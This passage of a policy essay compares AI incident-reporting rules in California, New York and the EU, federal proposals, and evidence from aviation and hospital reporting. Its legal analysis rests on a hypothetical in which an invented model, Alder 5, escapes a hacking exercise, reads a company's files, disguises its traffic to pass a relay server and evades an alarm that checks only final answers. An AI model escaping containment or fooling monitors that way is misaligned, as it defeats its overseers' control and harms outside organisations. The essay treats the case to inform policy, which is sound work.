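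| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Largely the same as California's | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determining that an incident happened | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities |
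| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | State agencies may withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger safety | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
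| Lessons for other developers | Yearly anonymised summary, first due in 2027; no duty to warn developers | Yearly report; no specific duty to warn developers | No specific duty to warn developers |

The fines give developers very different incentives to comply. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and its annual revenue is $40 billion. A $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh that loss, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which would outweigh the loss even if the chance of being caught were just under 2%. Actual fines would probably be well below the maximum, though a company caught hiding an incident would also lose customers' trust.

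The last row of the table matters most for information sharing. California's office may pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't list rival developers as recipients. OpenAI couldn't use a yearly summary of, say, three incidents to work out which of its alarms to check.

### An escape that does no lasting damage

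In a test case, Alder 5, an unreleased model from the invented developer Alder, breaks out of a hacking exercise and reads a logistics company's files, but does no lasting damage.

Alder probably wouldn't have to report this escape in California. SB 53 covers models that are still in training, but the escape injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for reporting is deception, which probably doesn't apply either. Alder's alarm checked only the model's final answers, so the model could avoid setting it off without deception.

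The answer is less clear if Alder 5 disguised its traffic as a routine software download to get past the relay server, because it would then have deceived Alder to defeat a control. The exercise tested hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably wouldn't apply. Alder would still have to decide whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

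SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A candid developer might well mention the escape in its summary, but this duty covers risk assessments and doesn't require an account of each incident.

New York's amended Act probably leads to the same answer but allows less time to reach it. Under the June 2025 version, Alder would have found it harder to justify not reporting, because its model had acted on its own and shown that Alder couldn't contain it.

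EU law is the least clear of the three. A break-in with no lasting damage is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. But if the files contained customers' personal details, reading them might breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Alder could reply that the AI Act excludes testing and development before a model's release. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Alder 5 reached a real company, but the Act seems to define such testing as planned trials, not escapes. Alder would find it much harder to rely on the exclusion if the model was already on sale.

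None of these reporting duties requires Alder to tell the logistics company. If the logistics company discovers the break-in itself, European data protection law may require it to notify a regulator within 72 hours. It could therefore have a clearer legal duty to report the break-in than Alder, whose model broke in.

### Federal proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had not imposed a general duty to report frontier AI incidents. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says federal AI legislation has largely stalled but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The nearest opportunity to legislate is the year-end defence bill, and the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that lawmakers are negotiating over adding chip export controls to it. The exemption proposed by Senators Banks and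 Schiff would permit developers to share information but not require them to.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require developers to report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. It would cover only companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

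*We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's account of a draft bill that Anthropic took to lawmakers in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant calls the bill "a bad joke". A high threshold is easier to defend for blocking a model than for requiring a report, because a report burdens the developer much less. If Congress used the same figures for both, the law would not require a report on Alder's escape.

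Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than mandatory reporting and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Developers of permitted models would still need rules on what to report under such a ban.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration has used its existing powers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency with powers set by statute.

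Unpredictable government action may discourage sharing more than a defined reporting duty would. A developer that voluntarily tells officials about a dangerous capability can't be sure whether they will ask questions or order it to withdraw the model.

### Would a legal duty reduce voluntary sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting requirements. It warns that vague definitions would produce inconsistent reports and that broad ones would make serious cases hard to pick out. It also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause.

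The first concern has limited force under California's law, because a developer's 15 days to report an incident start when it discovers it, whether or not it tells anyone else. If Alder warns Birch about a reportable incident, Alder already has a duty to report it, and Birch doesn't acquire a duty to report what Alder's model did. But the warning would show when Alder knew about the incident, so a company that had missed its deadline, or had decided that an unclear case wasn't reportable, would have a reason to keep quiet.

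A law that requires companies to report incidents once they discover them can also discourage them from looking. When Anthropic searched its old test records in July 2026, it could have stopped after the first incident and avoided further embarrassment. If every discovery had also brought legal trouble, a less conscientious company might not have searched at all. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring reasonable searches and by being more lenient about incidents that companies find and report themselves.

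The risk of too many reports depends on how the law defines an incident. If Anthropic had been required to report every transcript that its larger search flagged at first, officials would have received about 2.3 million transcripts for each of the four incidents. If it had been required to report confirmed entry into another organisation's system, even without damage, they would have received four reports. A precise definition can therefore cover some harmless events without overwhelming the authority.

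Staged reporting addresses much of the concern about deadlines. The EU code separates the first report from the later analysis, which allows for corrections like the one Anthropic made to its explanation of its incidents about six weeks after publishing it.

### Amodei's case for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still believes that companies can improve one another's conduct voluntarily, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

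This works best for practices that recruits can see. An engineer can choose a company because it publishes its risk reports, but can't easily compare how honestly two companies warn their rivals in private.

Amodei also wants legislation. His five principles include risk assessments when a developer starts training a frontier model, starts using one internally, or releases one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that developers would have to publicly disclose serious incidents caused by their models. If Alder's escape counted as serious, other developers would learn of it without waiting for an official to tell them.

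According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues for compulsion on the grounds that one company dropping its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Ya Libnan's reprint of their column, *AI leaders beg* (2026), quotes Amodei's conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

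A reporting law doesn't guarantee compliance, but it applies to companies outside the FMF, such as xAI and Mistral AI. A member can leave the FMF's agreement, but to avoid a legal duty it would have to break the law or leave the market.

A law can still produce reports with little in them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write requirements that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and sees this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". Regulators would need some way to compare the two. Evaluators with the "employee-like access" that Amodei calls for could help, if they are allowed to tell regulators about incidents the company left out.

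Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules. This protects victims, but it leaves developers' lawyers with a reason to keep reports as short as possible.

### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to hold back smaller rivals. According to Ya Libnan, he argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models. He said the rules don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

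He was responding to the whole plan, including audits, tests and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. His objection is weaker against a duty to report incidents. If compliance cost $500,000 a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million, but 0.1% for a company that earns $500 million. SB 53's fines and Anthropic's June framework both use $500 million as a threshold, so neither would apply to the start-up.

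However, a small company that falls below the thresholds might have a serious incident and no duty to report it. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A protected voluntary channel could take reports from small developers without imposing fixed costs on all of them.

### Evidence from other industries

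Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported mistakes, and they filed only about 15 reports a year. In 2001, a new law made reporting compulsory, but it also kept reports confidential and protected the people who made them. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year.

In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. People in aviation still send NASA more than 10,000 voluntary reports a month.

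Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report near misses as well as harm. Reports of serious harm go to the state health department, which licenses hospitals, and to a separate Patient Safety Authority. Near misses go only to the Authority, which can't punish hospitals. The Authority receives well over 200,000 reports a year, most of them about events that did no harm. This shows that near-miss reporting doesn't have to be voluntary to draw many reports, though nobody can easily check whether hospitals report every near miss.

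A legal duty to report achieves little when staff don't recognise what they should report. The federal inspector general who found that American hospitals missed most harm to patients also examined state reporting laws in 2012. An estimated 12% of harmful events nationwide met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals had reported only about 1% of all harmful events.

These cases suggest that fear of punishment discourages reporting more than a legal requirement does, but they don't prove that the same is true of AI developers. Denmark introduced mandatory reporting and protection for those who report at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects, and none of the examples involved a few close competitors deciding what to tell one another.

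### Combining a duty with protected sharing

Congress combined compulsory and voluntary reporting in one law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Under the law, companies that run essential services are to report substantial cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours. Companies can report lesser incidents voluntarily with the same protections, including limits on using the reports against them in court or regulatory action. CISA must publish anonymised findings every quarter. Congress left the details to CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rules.

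A version for frontier AI could divide events as follows.

| Type of event | Example | Who must be told | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious event | A model enters an outside company's system | The authority and the affected company, within 72 hours | The report stays confidential, but the developer remains liable for harm |
| Near miss | A network filter stops a model at the edge of its test environment | Nobody; the developer or its staff may tell a neutral body | Regulators can't use the report to punish the developer, and the employer can't punish the person who made it |

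A model entering another organisation's system belongs in the first row even if it does no damage, because that organisation needs to check its records and the developer may be wrong about the damage. A blocked escape has no outside victim, so there is less reason to require a report and more reason to make reporting easy.

The authority would also have to share lessons. After hearing from Alder, it might have ten days to ask all frontier developers, in a notice, whether their alarms check only final answers. It could leave out Alder's name and commercial details, though rivals might still guess the source.

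A rule like this would need staff who can decide quickly which incidents matter, as the nuclear industry learned after Three Mile Island. The notices should reach developers that never joined the Frontier Model Forum, and auditors could check whether each recipient acted on them.
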